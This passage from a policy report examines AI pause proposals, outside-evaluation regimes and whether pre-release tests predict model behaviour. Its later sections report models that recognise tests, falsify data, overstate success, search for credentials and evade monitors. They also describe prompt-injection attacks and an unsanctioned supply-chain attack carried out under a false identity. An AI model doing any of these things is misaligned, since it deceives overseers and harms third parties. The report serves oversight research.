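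The non-profits would limit capability instead, which is harder to check. A court would need agreed tests, and would often learn that a model was too capable only after a company had trained it. Inspectors would also struggle to tell an AI system that directs research from one that helps a researcher write code. A limit on computing power would avoid some of these problems but miss models that improve through better methods. Supporters can reply that a halt could do a lot of good even if it stopped only the largest runs. The alternative is also hard to verify, since outsiders often have to trust companies' accounts of their own tests.

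Countries that do not join are a more serious problem. The Trump administration has declined to regulate AI on a large scale partly because it fears falling behind China, and a California court cannot stop a Chinese laboratory. FLI argued in 2023 that other countries could not catch up in six months, which was reasonable for a six-month pause but does not work for a freeze with no end date. Supporters of an open-ended halt therefore need an international agreement. An American freeze might make one easier to reach by showing that the United States was serious, or harder by giving up leverage.

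While training is paused, chipmakers would also keep improving their chips, and researchers would keep finding better ways to use them. When the pause ended, a developer might be able to train a far stronger model in one step, and nobody would have learned from the models in between. Critics of pauses call this buildup an overhang.

Governments could reduce the danger by raising the limit in steps instead of removing it all at once. The danger is smaller under the 2025 signatories' proposal, because companies could keep building models below superintelligence. The non-profits' freeze would let more progress build up, although their ban on AI-directed research would slow some of it. If governments could not make companies restart gradually, a long freeze might end with a more dangerous jump than the one it was meant to prevent.

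### The cost of waiting

Mark Zuckerberg wrote in August 2026 that AI would bring more people "prosperity, health, and freedom" (Athrappully, 2026, *AI Labs Say Their Tech Could Kill Everyone*). FLI replies that people can have these benefits from AI tools built for particular problems, such as curing diseases. This defends the 2025 statement fairly well. It is less convincing as a defence of the non-profits' freeze, which would stop a general model that was better at medicine as well as one that was better at hacking.

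A freeze could delay safety improvements too. If a court had imposed one just after OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol, the company could not have replaced Sol with Astra, which was more capable but generally broke rules less often in OpenAI's tests. OpenAI might have trained Sol to behave better without making it more capable, and a well-drafted order would allow that. But behavior and capability often improve together, so a strict limit on capability would probably rule out some safer models.

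How much these drawbacks matter depends on how likely a catastrophe is. If the chance is anywhere near what some of the executives have suggested, the harm from a delay of a year or two is minor by comparison. The longer the pause, the more whether it is justified depends on whether anyone uses the time to make AI safer.

### Six months after the 2023 letter

FLI's letter did not lead to a pause, so nobody knows what governments and researchers would have done with one. The six months that followed do show how quickly institutions acted while development continued.

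Some governments moved quickly. The British government set up a Frontier AI Taskforce, which later became the AI Security Institute that tested Astra. In June 2023 the European Parliament agreed its position on an AI law that did not come into force until August 2024. In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and Meta, promised the White House they would let outside experts test their models before release.

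Companies kept building as well. In July Elon Musk, who had signed the letter, announced his own AI company, xAI. Meta released Llama 2, the successor to its leaked model, for anyone to download. Llama 2 was weaker than GPT-4, so the proposed pause would not have covered it. OpenAI said that for at least part of this period it was not training GPT-5.

By late September 2023 Congress had not created a regulator or a liability rule for AI, and no government had a working system for tracking large training runs. President Biden signed an order at the end of October requiring companies to report the largest runs, but Trump revoked it in January 2025. Six months would have been too short for most of what FLI wanted, as FLI had admitted.

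Critics can fairly conclude that politicians might have wasted a pause, but a pause might also have changed how politicians behaved. Companies that could not train their next model until rules existed would have had a strong reason to help write them, whereas in 2023 they lost nothing when lawmakers were slow. The British taskforce suggests that a determined government can build something useful within months, even without a pause. The record of 2023 is therefore weaker evidence against pausing in general than against a short pause with a fixed end.

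A pause that ends only when a condition is met avoids the problem of a deadline that comes too early. But it continues if lawmakers do nothing, and anyone who benefits from it has a reason to keep the condition from being met. Whoever sets the condition would have to specify what evidence would satisfy it and who would judge that evidence.

### On what the case depends

The case for a pause is strongest if powerful AI is likely to cause serious harm before institutions are ready, and if those institutions would be ready sooner with training paused. Governments would need to be able to detect large violations, and enough of the leading countries and companies would have to take part that the others could not overtake them during the pause. Governments would also need a condition for ending the pause that developers could realistically meet, and a way to restart without a sudden jump in capability.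 The claim that only a pause is enough also requires that no outside authority could tell which models are safe to build, since an authority that could would need to stop only the unsafe ones.

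## The view that outside standards should decide when a model proceeds

Supporters of outside standards want governments to create an authority that can tell safe models from unsafe ones. Companies would keep building more powerful models, but the authority would decide which tests mattered and could hold back a model that failed them. These supporters agree with campaigners for a pause that companies should not judge their own models, but like the companies, they do not want to halt everyone at once.

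The most detailed proposals come from Anthropic, one of the companies they would apply to. In June 2026 it wanted outsiders to review developers' safety claims and a government agency to have some power over releases. By 30 November its chief executive, Dario Amodei, also wanted the government to be able to stop a training run. He calls this approach pacing the frontier, which was also the title of a July 2026 letter, *Pacing the Frontier*.

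### Anthropic's June framework

Anthropic earlier supported laws that only required companies to publish information. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei explains that in 2023 and 2024 nobody knew exactly what form the dangers would take or how best to test for them. A law written then might have created pointless paperwork and missed the real risks, whereas publication would at least give legislators evidence for better rules later. He thinks they now have that evidence, above all from Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model with unusual hacking ability. He wants governments to treat frontier models like aircraft, with technical tests and a regulator that can block or reverse a release.

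Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026) proposes rules for developers whose models take more than 10²⁵ calculations to train and who either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. These developers would test for four dangers: biological weapons, hacking, loss of control over AI, and automated research that could make the other three worse. They would report publicly at least every six months on the risks of their models, including any much riskier ones that only their staff use.

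Each developer would also have to bring in a qualified outside evaluator. The evaluator would read the unredacted report, examine the developer's most capable models and question its staff. It would then publish a review, which could dispute the developer's estimate of the risk.

Amodei's essay describes this arrangement as mandatory testing by a third party, which makes it sound stricter than it is. Under the framework, the developer runs the main tests, and the evaluator examines the models and reviews the developer's conclusions. Anthropic also did not require a finished review before each release. A company releasing models at OpenAI's 2026 pace could launch two flagship models between risk reports, covered only by its own system cards.

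Anthropic was least sure about the power to block a model, and offered legislators several options. Under one, an agency could act if a developer failed to publish a required report, chose an evaluator with a conflict of interest, or gave the evaluator too little time or access. It could also act if the developer's assessment or the outside evaluation found a significant risk of catastrophe despite the safeguards. The agency could fine the company, bar it from releasing more models until it fixed the problem and, in extreme cases, restrict a model already in use.

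When SecureBio got less time with Astra than agreed, it could only disclose this. If the rule about time had been law and SecureBio had been OpenAI's official evaluator, an agency could have treated such a short testing period as a violation.

Anthropic also suggested limits on the agency. One option would require it to go to court before imposing a penalty. Another would forbid it to act on its own assessment of a model's danger, so it could do nothing about a model it thought was dangerous as long as the developer and its evaluator both disagreed. This limit protects companies from arbitrary officials, but it leaves the most important judgement with an evaluator that the developer may have chosen. To counter "evaluator shopping", in which companies look for the most lenient reviewer, Anthropic proposed that agencies rate evaluators and assign the best ones to developers at random.

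### Amodei's autumn essays

On 12 September, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that publishing and testing were no longer enough. He had become convinced that companies must improve AI more slowly so that work on its risks could keep up. He proposed that companies admit embedded evaluators, that democratic governments and the industry govern the pace of AI together, and that the United States seek cooperation with China on safety while keeping its export controls.

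His essay of 30 November turned this into an outline for a law, with five principles that would apply only to companies at or near the frontier. Mynavi News, a Japanese news site, and Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), a hostile commentary on an American political blog, describe them in similar terms:

1. Developers would have to assess a new frontier model's risks before training it and before using it internally, as well as before release. They would also have to disclose serious incidents.
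2. Government agencies, or private testers they license, would test and audit the models. The government could block a release, a training run or internal use if the risk was unacceptable.
3. Every frontier company would have to admit embedded evaluators.
4. Companies would have to observe a waiting period, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before using a significantly more capable model to improve later ones.
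5. An agency would set capability thresholds and the safety and security requirements for each. It could block the training or use of any model that crossed a threshold without meeting them.

Two of these ideas go well beyond the June framework. The government could intervene before a model exists, and the agency would set the limits itself instead of waiting for an evaluator's finding. The agency could act if a model was too capable for its developer's safeguards, without having to show that the model was about to cause harm.

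Amodei's capability thresholds resemble those in companies' own safety frameworks, except that a public body would set and enforce them, much as Evan Hubinger of Anthropic had urged. Amodei rejects a pause, yet his thresholds would cause one whenever safeguards fell far enough behind. His plan still differs from a pause with a condition for ending it, because training would continue until an agency found a reason to stop it.

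Some supporters of stricter limits consider Amodei's outline too weak. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) reports that safety experts thought it would fail to stop the most dangerous advances. Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman, responded to Amodei's essay by promoting a bill he had written with Senator Bernie Sanders to ban AI too powerful for people to control. Casar and Amodei disagree about whether a company could ever produce good enough evidence to justify building such a system. If no company could, an agency could not settle the matter by waiting for test results.

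Anthropic has started to follow some of the principles on its own, although Parekh (2026), in *AI*, notes that Amodei calls these steps experiments, not permanent commitments. Amodei welcomed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six technology companies signed in September, but warned that the public would be in danger if even one company broke its promises, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026).

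### What the law already requires

Developers already have some legal duties. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a research institute in Washington, compares American and foreign rules up to June 2026. It concludes that the strictest state bills made little progress, while more modest ones that resembled existing industry practice became law.

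| Rule or proposal | Who tests or reviews | At what stage | Power to block a model | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | The developer; the European Commission may also test | Before release and while the model is on sale | The Commission can make a developer restrict, withdraw or recall a model | Duties began in August 2025, enforcement in August 2026 |
| EU Code of Practice, Safety and Security chapter | The developer, usually with outside evaluators | Before release and afterwards | None of its own | Voluntary |
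| California's SB 53 | The developer | By release, with separate reports on internal use | None; fines for violations | In force since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | The developer | By release | None; fines for violations | Takes effect in January 2027 |
| FRONTIER Act | The developer, yearly auditors and, for the largest companies, licensed verifiers | Before release and internal use | Verifiers can prescribe corrections | Federal bill |
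| Anthropic's June framework | The developer, with an outside evaluator | At release and at least every six months | Several options for an agency | Proposal |
| Amodei's November principles | The developer, and a government agency or licensed testers | Before training, internal use and release | An agency could block all three | Proposal |

The European Union has gone furthest, with an AI Act that obliges developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to evaluate them and reduce serious risks. A voluntary Code of Practice explains how to meet these duties, though a company can comply with the Act without signing it. Companies that sign the code's Safety and Security chapter agree to bring in outside evaluators, unless their model is comparable to one already known to be safe enough or they cannot find anyone suitable. The code suggests allowing at least 20 business days for most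 of these evaluations.

California and New York mostly require developers to publish information. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, a post about its proposals, points out that developers must publish a safety framework and system cards. They do not have to use an outside evaluator or get anyone's approval before releasing a model, though California requires them to disclose how far they used an outside evaluator.

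NPR reported that no law requires third-party evaluation, although Illinois has passed SB 315, which requires outside audits. The two are consistent for now because the audits do not start until 2028. An audit may also be much narrower than an evaluation. An auditor can check that a company followed its safety framework without testing a model, while an evaluator investigates what the model can do. If NPR meant that no law requires outsiders to test models, its statement could still be true in 2028, depending on what the Illinois auditors have to examine.

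Californian legislators considered two other approaches in 2025. As introduced, SB 813 would have let the state's attorney general approve private bodies to certify AI models. Certification would have been voluntary, but a certified developer would have had a defence in lawsuits over harm the model caused. AB 1405 would have made AI auditors register with the state and follow rules on independence. Anthropic and Amodei reject the kind of legal protection SB 813 offered. They want developers to remain liable for carelessness, even those that have followed every safety rule, because developers would otherwise have little reason to do more than the rules require.

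The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill from Representative Jay Obernolte, is the most complete plan in Congress. It would require large developers to publish a safety framework and hire an outside auditor each year to check that they were following it. Developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would also face a deeper assessment by an "independent verification organization" licensed by the Department of Commerce. The organization's staff would judge whether the company was keeping the risk of catastrophe acceptably low.

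Obernolte's bill defines a catastrophe much more broadly than OpenAI defines severe harm, which starts at thousands of victims or hundreds of billions of dollars. Under the bill, a single incident could count if it killed or seriously injured more than 50 people, or caused more than $1 billion in property damage. An outside standard could therefore matter even if OpenAI follows its own rules, since those rules don't cover an attack that kills 200 people.

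The bill is more lenient about risk, since it defines a risk as acceptable if the model's expected benefits outweigh it. A verifier would have to weigh the chance of a catastrophe against benefits such as medical research, and OpenAI's tests of Astra's dangerous abilities don't measure those benefits. A very useful model might pass despite a risk that many people would refuse to accept.

Amodei wants any federal law to set a minimum and let states go further in most areas. Stanton (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* that federal legislation had largely stalled by the end of November. Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January and may pass a bill, but President Trump has dismissed calls for regulation.

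His administration has nevertheless blocked models. In June the Department of Commerce used export controls to make Anthropic suspend access to its newest models, and the White House reportedly pressed OpenAI to limit its next release. Informal negotiations ended both restrictions within weeks, according to *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* (Ramzanali and Lenhart, 2026). In August the administration introduced a voluntary scheme that lets developers submit a model for government testing up to 30 days before release. Masnick (2026) objects in *Trump's AI Framework Is So Bad* that the White House decided not to publish the rules.

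These episodes weaken the claim that government control over AI releases would be radical. They also give companies a reason to want a law. Without published standards, a developer cannot know in advance which models officials will stop, and outsiders cannot tell whether a company made its model safer or just negotiated well.

### Aircraft and medicines

Amodei compares AI to cars, aircraft and drugs, which can all kill many people if companies design or use them badly. The aircraft comparison fits Anthropic's June framework in one respect, because aircraft manufacturers also do much of the testing themselves. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) authorizes some of their employees to do certification work on its behalf.

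Boeing's 737 MAX shows how outside oversight can fail. The FAA certified the aircraft in 2017 after leaving much of the work to Boeing. Two of the planes crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. Congressional investigators later found that Boeing had withheld important information about the flight-control software from the FAA. A regulator that relies on a company's tests also relies on the company to report what matters. Developers of frontier models could leave something out even more easily, because fewer outsiders understand the product.

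The FAA then grounded the 737 MAX for 20 months. It could because everyone knew where the planes were and each one needed permission to fly. A government could similarly order OpenAI to switch off a model that runs on OpenAI's computers. But it could not recall a model that anyone can download, or one that thieves have copied, so any effective decision to withhold such a model has to be made before release.

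Aviation rules also cover the period before a product's release, which most AI laws neglect. A manufacturer needs the FAA's permission to fly a prototype, since a test flight can kill people on the ground. Testing an AI model can also harm outsiders, as when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test. Amodei's proposal to regulate training and internal use is closer to aviation practice than a law that covers only releases.

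Drug regulation is a similar precedent. An American company must notify the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) at least 30 days before it first tries a new drug on people, and the agency can stop the trial. To get the drug approved for a particular use, the company must provide evidence that its benefits outweigh its risks. The FRONTIER Act would apply much the same standard to AI, but an AI-assisted cyberattack mostly harms people who never chose to use the model, while patients in a drug trial mostly bear the risks themselves and have agreed to do so.

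The evidence is also much weaker for AI. Researchers can test a drug against a placebo and count how many patients in each group recover, but they have no comparable experiment for biological weapons. AI also lacks aviation's long accident record, so a certificate for a frontier model would provide much less assurance than one for an airliner, even if as many people had worked on it.

Speed is another obstacle. According to Amodei, a drug typically takes seven or eight years to get through the regulatory process in the United States or Europe. If AI models took that long, GPT-3, from 2020, would still be under review. Amodei wants faster approval for medicines because he expects AI to produce many good ones. He therefore has in mind a regulator with the FDA's power to refuse but a much shorter timetable, and he has not shown that an agency could make such decisions well in weeks.

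He also concedes that aircraft may soon be the wrong comparison. He thinks governments may need stricter measures if AI systems become more like nuclear material that someone could make into a weapon. No country lets companies sell such material just because it has passed a safety test.

### Tests that may soon be out of date

Officials would have to enforce tests that researchers are still inventing. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) makes this criticism of a plan that OpenAI published in June, eight days before Anthropic's. The plan described in some detail how federal law would override state law, but was much vaguer about how to measure a model's risk, where to set the thresholds and who would do the assessing. If Congress enacted the override first, it could remove working state laws before it had anything to replace them.

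A test can go out of date within months, as may have happened with two of OpenAI's biology question sets. If a law had named those sets, developers would have to keep using them and could cite the results as proof of compliance.

The European Union's AI Act presumes that a model is powerful enough for its stricter rules if training it took more than 10²⁵ calculations. A critic quoted by Hot Air calls that threshold outdated and estimates that training today's frontier models takes about 10²⁷, a hundred times as many.

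Legislators can avoid much of this by writing the duty into law and letting an agency choose and update the tests. Anthropic wants a yearly review of which companies the rules cover. Under the FRONTIER Act, each verifier would propose its own methods and explain how it would keep them current. The Department of Commerce could revoke a verifier's licence if technology made its methods obsolete. A verifier could also lose its licence if a model it had approved turned out not to be acceptably safe, unless it had identified the problem and the developer had ignored its advice. This would give verifiers a good reason to report faults their clients would rather not hear about.

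The bill is less flexible about which models it covers, because officials could raise its computing threshold but not lower it. That makes sense if dangerous abilities always require more computing power, but Anthropic expects that developers may eventually be able to train a dangerous model with less. An agency would then have no authority over the model, even though it saw the danger.

In *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful*, Taylor (2026), who established the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), calls for the tests to be public and standardized. He thinks the ability to check AI systems is falling further behind what they can do. Public tests would let outsiders compare companies, but published questions may end up in a model's training data, as OpenAI suspected had happened with Astra. School examiners deal with this problem by publishing the syllabus and past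 papers while keeping the next paper secret, and an AI agency could do the same.

Even improved tests will be incomplete. Liccardo, a congressman from California, argues that developers cannot predict or explain everything their models do, which limits what any test can establish. This is a good reason to keep other protections, such as monitoring and liability, but not to leave the tests to developers, who face the same limit.

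### Rules that suit the companies already ahead

Hot Air accuses Anthropic of wanting rules that would put the big American companies on an equal footing and keep others out. Anthropic does have an interest in the outcome. It had recently sold shares to the public at a valuation of about $1.5 trillion, and a company of that size can afford auditors more easily than a newcomer.

The critic quoted by Hot Air adds that Anthropic's threshold of 10²⁵ calculations, in sample legislation it gave to Congress, would cover companies far from the frontier. But the June framework also requires a company to earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion on research. It would not cover a start-up with ten engineers, even one that crossed the computing threshold. The companies with the most reason to complain are well-funded newcomers that spend billions on research before they have much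 revenue, and they can probably afford an evaluator.

Amodei's position on liability also counts against the accusation. An established company that wanted regulation for its own protection would probably ask for what SB 813 offered, a certificate it could show in court, and Anthropic does not want that protection. Still, rules can favour large companies unintentionally, for example if regulators learn about good practice from the laboratories they talk to most. Amodei hopes that Anthropic's experience will show legislators how pacing could work. That would be useful, but it would give one company considerable influence over rules for its competitors.

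Foreign competitors may benefit most. Hot Air quotes a report that Kimi K3.1 Pro, a Chinese model published in November, was only 0.6 points behind Astra on one capability index. American regulators could not inspect the laboratory that built it. They could set conditions for selling foreign models in the United States, as the EU does in Europe, but this would not stop people elsewhere from using a model they had already downloaded.

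Amodei responds that the government should slow Chinese developers by blocking shipments of chips and chipmaking equipment to China and cutting off Chinese access to data centres abroad. Zvi Mowshowitz, who is usually more critical of Anthropic, agrees that America's lead is large enough to allow reasonable precautions. If the index is right, the lead is small and the argument is much weaker, though a single index is not enough to judge by.

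### Who would judge the models

A government that sets standards needs people who understand the models and who can earn far more at the companies. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, wants Congress to give CAISI at least $84 million a year. A draft federal bill, the Great American AI Act, would authorize $100 million a year and have CAISI oversee private verifiers, according to LawAI, a research institute on AI law. The largest developers covered by the FRONTIER Act would each have spent an average of at least $3.3 billion a year on AI. A $100 million budget for CAISI would be about 3% of that amount.

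An agency does not need to match a developer's spending, because checking a model costs much less than building one. SecureBio learned a lot about GPT-5.5 in about a week. But an agency that could not hire enough experts would probably accept developers' conclusions, as the FAA did with Boeing.

Reformers disagree about whether government or private evaluators should come first. Anthropic would start with private evaluators and have the government supplement or even replace them once it had the skill. *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, proposes that the government start the work and gradually hand it to private bodies if a healthy market for them develops. The government would approve those bodies and could always overrule them. Ramzanali and Lenhart want a new expert agency that would also deal with competition and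 data protection. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has proposed a body like the one through which American stockbrokers regulate themselves, which would have plenty of expertise but would leave the industry in charge of its own rules.

Anthropic's order is quicker because evaluators such as SecureBio already exist. ARI's is safer if those evaluators are not yet independent enough. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) argues that safety claims still rely entirely on companies' own tests or on outside testers the companies selected. Hot Air goes further, claiming that the outside auditors are separate from Anthropic in law but not in practice, since many share its funders and come from the same AI safety movement. It gives little evidence that this has changed any evaluator's findings, but a small field where people often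 know one another needs clear rules on money and employment. Anthropic proposes a shared industry fund to pay evaluators, disclosure of their financial interests, and a waiting period before they can take a job with a developer. If the government paid and assigned evaluators from the start, companies would have less influence over them, even if personal ties remained.

### One document for the law and another for use

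Zvi doubts that a law could make developers' reports honest. He values the risk reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and sometimes Google have published, which often contain facts that embarrass the company. But he doesn't see how a law could stop a less willing company from meeting the requirement with an empty report. He names xAI and Meta as companies that might try this, and thinks Anthropic, OpenAI and Google could do it too.

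Zvi's main evidence is that Anthropic wrote a Frontier Compliance Framework to comply with SB 53 and kept its Responsible Scaling Policy separate. He concludes that the company will, if it has to, submit one document to satisfy the law and keep another "for real".

A company may have an innocent reason to promise less in its legal document than in its voluntary policy. It can face penalties for breaking a promise in the legal document, so its lawyers will want that document to contain only what the law demands. The public loses nothing as long as the stricter voluntary policy stays in place. But the company can change that policy whenever it likes, as Anthropic did in February 2026, and only the weaker legal document would then still bind it.

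Auditing whether a company follows its legal document would not solve this problem, because a company can follow a weak document to the letter. The verifiers in the FRONTIER Act would have to judge whether the document and the company's actual practices were adequate, a test that is harder to pass with careful wording. As a further check, Anthropic proposed in June that most of the reasoning behind a risk report should be public, and that readers should reach much the same conclusion as someone with all the company's information. An evaluator who had seen that information could say publicly whether readers would reach that conclusion.

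## Do tests before release predict what a model does afterwards?

Companies, licensed verifiers and government agencies would all judge a frontier model mainly by its test results. Those results are useful only if the model later behaves much as it did in the tests. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR that it is "very difficult" to make sure results mean much outside the settings testers used. Conrad Stosz, who chairs the AI Evaluator Forum, said it is hard to know whether the tests are sufficient, but he counted their results among the best safety evidence the industry has.

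Both views are reasonable, because tests predict some things much better than others. A model that does something dangerous in a test is clearly capable of it, but showing that a model won't do something is much harder, especially if the failure is rare, the model can recognise a test, or nobody has thought to look for that failure.

### How rare a failure can testers rule out?

A model that completes n test tasks without failing may still fail at similar tasks later. If its true failure rate is p and the tasks are independent, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − p)ⁿ. The upper limit on p with 95% confidence is the value at which testers would see no failures only 5% of the time. Solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 gives p ≈ 3/n when n is large, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

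In a hypothetical example, a model completes 54,000 test tasks without a serious failure. Its true failure rate could still be as high as 3 in 54,000, or 1 in 18,000. After release, people send it 1.2 billion requests a week. At that failure rate, about 67,000 of them would end in serious failures, though the test results are also consistent with none. This calculation assumes that the test tasks resemble real requests. If real requests are harder or stranger, the number of failures could be higher.

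OpenAI's simulation of coding work was about this size, but Astra received 34 serious flags, enough to estimate a failure rate of about 1 in 1,600. Allowing for chance alone, the rate could be anywhere from roughly 1 in 1,100 to 1 in 2,300.

Level 4 covers acts that belong to a wider plan against the user. Astra received no flags at that level, so the rule of three does apply, and the true rate could be as high as 1 in 18,000. Even this limit assumes that the monitor would recognise such a plan. According to OpenAI, the monitor had only ever given a level 4 flag by mistake or in artificial tests of the monitor. OpenAI has no real case to test it on, so nobody has seen it catch one.

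The best reply is that computers can run a great many tests. Apollo Research had only three days with Astra, but it ran one simulated research task 10,000 times and caught the model falsifying data labels in 17 runs, or 0.17%. If Apollo had run the task only 100 times, it would have had about an 84% chance of missing the falsification entirely. In another 20,000 runs, Apollo's instructions explained the harm that inaccurate data would do, and Astra falsified nothing. By the rule of three, we can say with 95% confidence that its true rate under those instructions is at most about 1 in 6,700.

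Even ten thousand runs of one task provide little evidence about what Astra would do in a different situation, such as whether it would falsify a company's accounts. Repeated runs of the same scenario also tend to resemble each other, so 500 runs spread over five scenarios are less informative than one run each of 500 scenarios. For most purposes, testers need many different situations more than many repetitions.

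A low failure rate per attempt can also understate the risk from attackers, who look for weak points and try again when they fail. Gray Swan tested Astra with 1,810 attacks that used hidden instructions, and estimated that an attacker allowed 15 attempts would succeed 8.5% of the time. The figure for GPT-5.6 Sol was much higher, at 27.0%.

### Forecasting failures from small samples

Testers can sometimes estimate the risk of a rare failure before it happens. Engineers do something similar with floods, since they may have to design a dam for the worst flood in a thousand years with only a century of records. They study how the size of the largest flood increases as the record gets longer, and extend the pattern. A tester could estimate how likely a model is to misbehave on each of several thousand prompts, measure how the highest probabilities rise as the set grows, and project the highest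 among millions. The projection would fail if real users' requests were of a different kind from the test prompts.

OpenAI describes its simpler coding simulation as a forecast of how misconduct will change when its staff move from one model to the next. Sol and Astra continued the same past conversations, so task difficulty could not explain the difference between their results. The forecast that Astra would receive about half as many serious flags as Sol is therefore more trustworthy than the exact rate for either model. OpenAI warns that the result is better evidence about use inside the company than about use by customers, who give the model different work.

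Minor misconduct might also serve as an early sign of serious misconduct, since it is much easier to measure. Astra was flagged at level 1 or 2, often for things like overstating its success, in 13.62% of tasks, compared with 19.46% for Sol. A few thousand tasks would have been enough to detect that difference. But from Sol to Astra, minor flags fell by 30% while serious ones fell by 53%, and flags for searching for credentials became more common. A tester who counted only minor flags would have correctly predicted that serious misconduct would fall, but would have underestimated how much, and could have missed the one kind of misconduct that got worse.

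Testers can also save computing power for difficult cases by repeating each test only as often as needed. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has published a tool, optstop, that repeats a test while the result is uncertain and stops once the estimate is precise or stable enough. It cannot help with a failure that never appears in the tests, because it would treat a long run of tests without failures as a precise result.

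### When a model recognises a test

Statistical limits are valid only if a model behaves the same way whether or not it thinks it is being tested. A model with evaluation awareness may not, and a larger sample would then only make the estimate of its test behavior more precise.

The most encouraging evidence comes from *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026). The researchers tested whether they could make simulated work so realistic that models would not notice it was simulated. They began with Petri, an open-source tool in which one AI model plays the users and the software around the model under test. Petri's simulations often looked fake, so they studied the requests that Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, sends to Anthropic's models, and built a close imitation.

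They then took records of AISI staff's sessions with Claude Code, had a model summarise the tasks, and ran the same tasks in their simulator. They showed a model one real session and one simulated session and asked which was more likely to come from an evaluation.

The best model at telling real sessions from simulated ones, a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5, was right 62% of the time. Guessing would be right half the time, and most models did worse than that. The researchers also loaded a single session into a model's memory and asked afterwards whether it had been an evaluation. The models answered yes about as often for real sessions as for simulated ones.

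The result covers only ordinary coding tasks, and the real sessions all came from one organisation and one model, Claude Sonnet 4.5. The study also included Claude Opus 4.1 and GPT-5, but the researchers did not run these comparisons on GPT-5. All three models date from 2025, and the researchers expected more capable models to recognise tests more easily.

The study mainly tested whether a model working as a research assistant would sabotage safety research. Models identified these scenarios as tests much more reliably than the coding sessions, and often explained that the work was unusually sensitive. Even when not asked about testing, the early Opus 4.5 mentioned that it might be in a test in 12.7% of these scenarios when it answered without reasoning first, and in 17.1% when it reasoned. The figures for Sonnet 4.5 were 26.5% and 36.3%. Souly and colleagues found no confirmed sabotage,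 but they could not rule out that a model would sabotage research only when confident it would not be caught.

They offer a good partial answer to this problem. If a model is suspicious because the task is unusual, it should be just as suspicious when someone gives it the same task in real life, so its behaviour in the test may still be a fair guide to what it does after release. Only suspicion that comes from flaws in the simulation makes the test misleading. This answer works for tasks that companies actually give to models, but less well for rare emergencies, where a real case might contain evidence of its reality that no simulation could copy.

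Other researchers are much more pessimistic. Dan Selsam of OpenAI wrote in an open statement, quoted by NPR, that "we are losing the ability to evaluate" models in situations where the models believe nobody is watching or controlling them. Apollo's results for Astra support his concern. In 41.1% of samples at the high reasoning setting, Astra wrote that it might be in an evaluation, compared with 27.7% for GPT-5.5 at the same setting. At Astra's highest setting, the figure was 50.6%. Apollo concluded that low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence for or against Astra's alignment, given this awareness and the short testing period. Those low rates include the 17 falsifications in 10,000 runs.

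Agents can also find clues unrelated to the task. AISI reported in April 2026 that an open-source agent called OpenClaw, running inside a closed test environment, had identified the institute by name. It also inferred who was operating it and worked out a timeline of some of the institute's research, despite the staff's first attempts to prevent this.

Selsam's warning and the study of simulated coding sessions are compatible. AISI successfully imitated routine coding work for models that are now a year old. Selsam was writing about newer models and about the situations where testers most want to know what a model does unobserved. If both are right, testers can measure everyday carelessness fairly well but are losing the ability to measure deliberate misconduct.

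Suspecting that its surroundings are fake does not always make a model behave better. The model may take risks it would otherwise avoid, as a pilot might in a flight simulator, and its suspicion may be wrong. In one of AISI's later tests, Astra claimed that a file's fingerprint, a code computed from the file's contents, must be fake because it had 63 characters instead of 64, but it did have 64. Models from other companies have attacked real systems after stating that parts of their surroundings were simulated. So a test in which a model breaks rules because it thinks nothing is real may still predict a real danger.

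Testers often read a model's reasoning to detect whether it suspects it is being tested, and OpenAI has found that Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than its predecessor's. This makes better behaviour in tests ambiguous, because a model that respects rules and a model that only pretends to when it recognises a test would both get a perfect score on an obvious one. *GPT 6 Astra the system card alignment and what comes next*, a critical commentary, disputes that some of Astra's apparent improvements are good news about its alignment and suggests they could be warning signs.

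Mallen is less worried about deliberate deception today. He told NPR there is now fairly strong evidence that current models do not game their tasks to serve any goal far beyond the task at hand. The failures themselves support his view, because a model carefully hiding bad intentions would probably not have attacked simulated software projects in front of a government institute, as Astra did.

### Two tests of Astra with opposite results

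In OpenAI's honeypot test, Astra never attacked the forbidden systems. When AISI gave it a different opportunity to break the rules, it did so in more than a quarter of runs.

*Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks* (Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2026) describes how AISI built the test. AISI had an AI model write 100 scenarios, each a hacking challenge with a target that the tested model had permission to attack. Most runs began with a summary of many hours of earlier, unsuccessful work, like the notes a long-running agent writes for itself when it runs out of memory. The tested model appeared to have internet access, although its instructions listed only certain local networks as targets. Other AI models actually simulated everything, including the internet and the people on it.

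The researchers tested whether Astra would try a supply-chain attack, in which an attacker plants malicious code in software that the target uses. Astra sometimes did this without the researchers suggesting it. In a typical case, it found that the target used an open-source program, which volunteers maintained and anyone could propose changes to. It researched the maintainer, wrote malicious code and created an account under a false identity. It then submitted the code to the maintainer for approval, sometimes after submitting harmless improvements to gain trust.

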